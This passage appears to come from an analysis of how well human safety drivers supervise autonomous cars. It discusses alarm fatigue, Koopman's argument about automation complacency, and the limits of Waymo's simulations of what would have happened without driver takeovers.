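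An alarm reduces this problem because the person no longer has to detect the failure alone, but false alarms create another. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, people worked on a main task while alarms sounded, and only a known share of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were genuine, so they responded to few when most were false.

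If only four in a thousand drives in the example crashed, about 668 takeovers at the middle threshold would avert three crashes. A driver who responded to alarms only as often as they were genuine would ignore more than 99 percent of them. People would probably respond more often in a moving car than in a low-stakes laboratory task, especially if the car was about to stop steering. Still, an s measured where genuine failures are frequent could be far too high for a fleet that rarely crashes.

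There are good arguments against the strongest form of Koopman's claim. For a better car to crash more often, the person's lapses must grow faster than the car's failures shrink. If the failure rate falls tenfold and the person used to miss 5 percent of failures, the person would have to miss more than half of them for crashes to increase. Operators can also reduce lapses by limiting shifts, putting two people in a car or using a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road.

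Waymo's test drivers also seem to have remained useful even though danger was rare. According to the company's simulations, their takeovers prevented about one contact per 210,000 miles. But they took control at least once every 210 miles on average, mostly for harmless reasons, which may have kept them alert. Someone who takes control once a year might not do as well.

An experiment could test this directly by exposing groups of drivers to the same emergency after different numbers of uneventful hours and false alarms. The share of drivers who avoid the crash would give s at each alarm rate. Such tests are expensive because each driver can face an unexpected emergency only once.

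### Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

In replay, researchers start with a real crash and consider whether a takeover would have prevented it. In its 2020 study, Waymo instead started with real takeovers and simulated what would have happened without them.

The simulations added 29 contacts to the 18 that really happened. If those 18 would also have happened without any takeovers, the drivers prevented 29 of 47 contacts, so P is 0.62. Excluding the eight in which a stopped Waymo car was hit from behind gives 29 of 39, or 0.74. Both figures describe human drivers who decided for themselves when to take over, and both include the combined effects of w, s and u. With 47 contacts, sampling error alone is about 14 percentage points in either direction.

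Errors in the simulation could matter more. If the simulator wrongly predicted a contact in one of every 2,000 harmless cases, then across more than 29,000 disengagements, about half of the 29 predicted contacts would be false. It could also miss real contacts, for example by simulating a cyclist as stopping in time when the cyclist would not have.

The simulator's prediction depends heavily on how the simulated road users behave. After the takeover, the recording shows how people responded to a car under human control, which may have slowed down or moved aside. The simulator has to replace those responses with what people would have done around a car that kept going. If the simulated road users never react, the simulator will predict too many contacts, and if they react too well, it will predict too few. Early takeovers are harder to simulate because the simulation has to run longer before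 any contact, which gives small errors more time to grow.

The method also can't show whether a different takeover would have worked. If a driver steps in four seconds before a simulated contact and avoids it, that is one success at four seconds. An intervention policy might have alerted the same driver two seconds later, or alerted someone who was reading. To estimate P for that policy, an analyst would need to simulate both the crash without a takeover and the person's response to the alarm.

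An analyst can check such a simulator against the contacts that really happened by starting it a few seconds before each one, without including the outcome, and counting how many it reproduces. Running it on stretches of autonomous driving that ended without contact would show how often it predicts contacts that don't happen. The first check would be rough because there are only 18 real contacts, but the second could use millions of miles.
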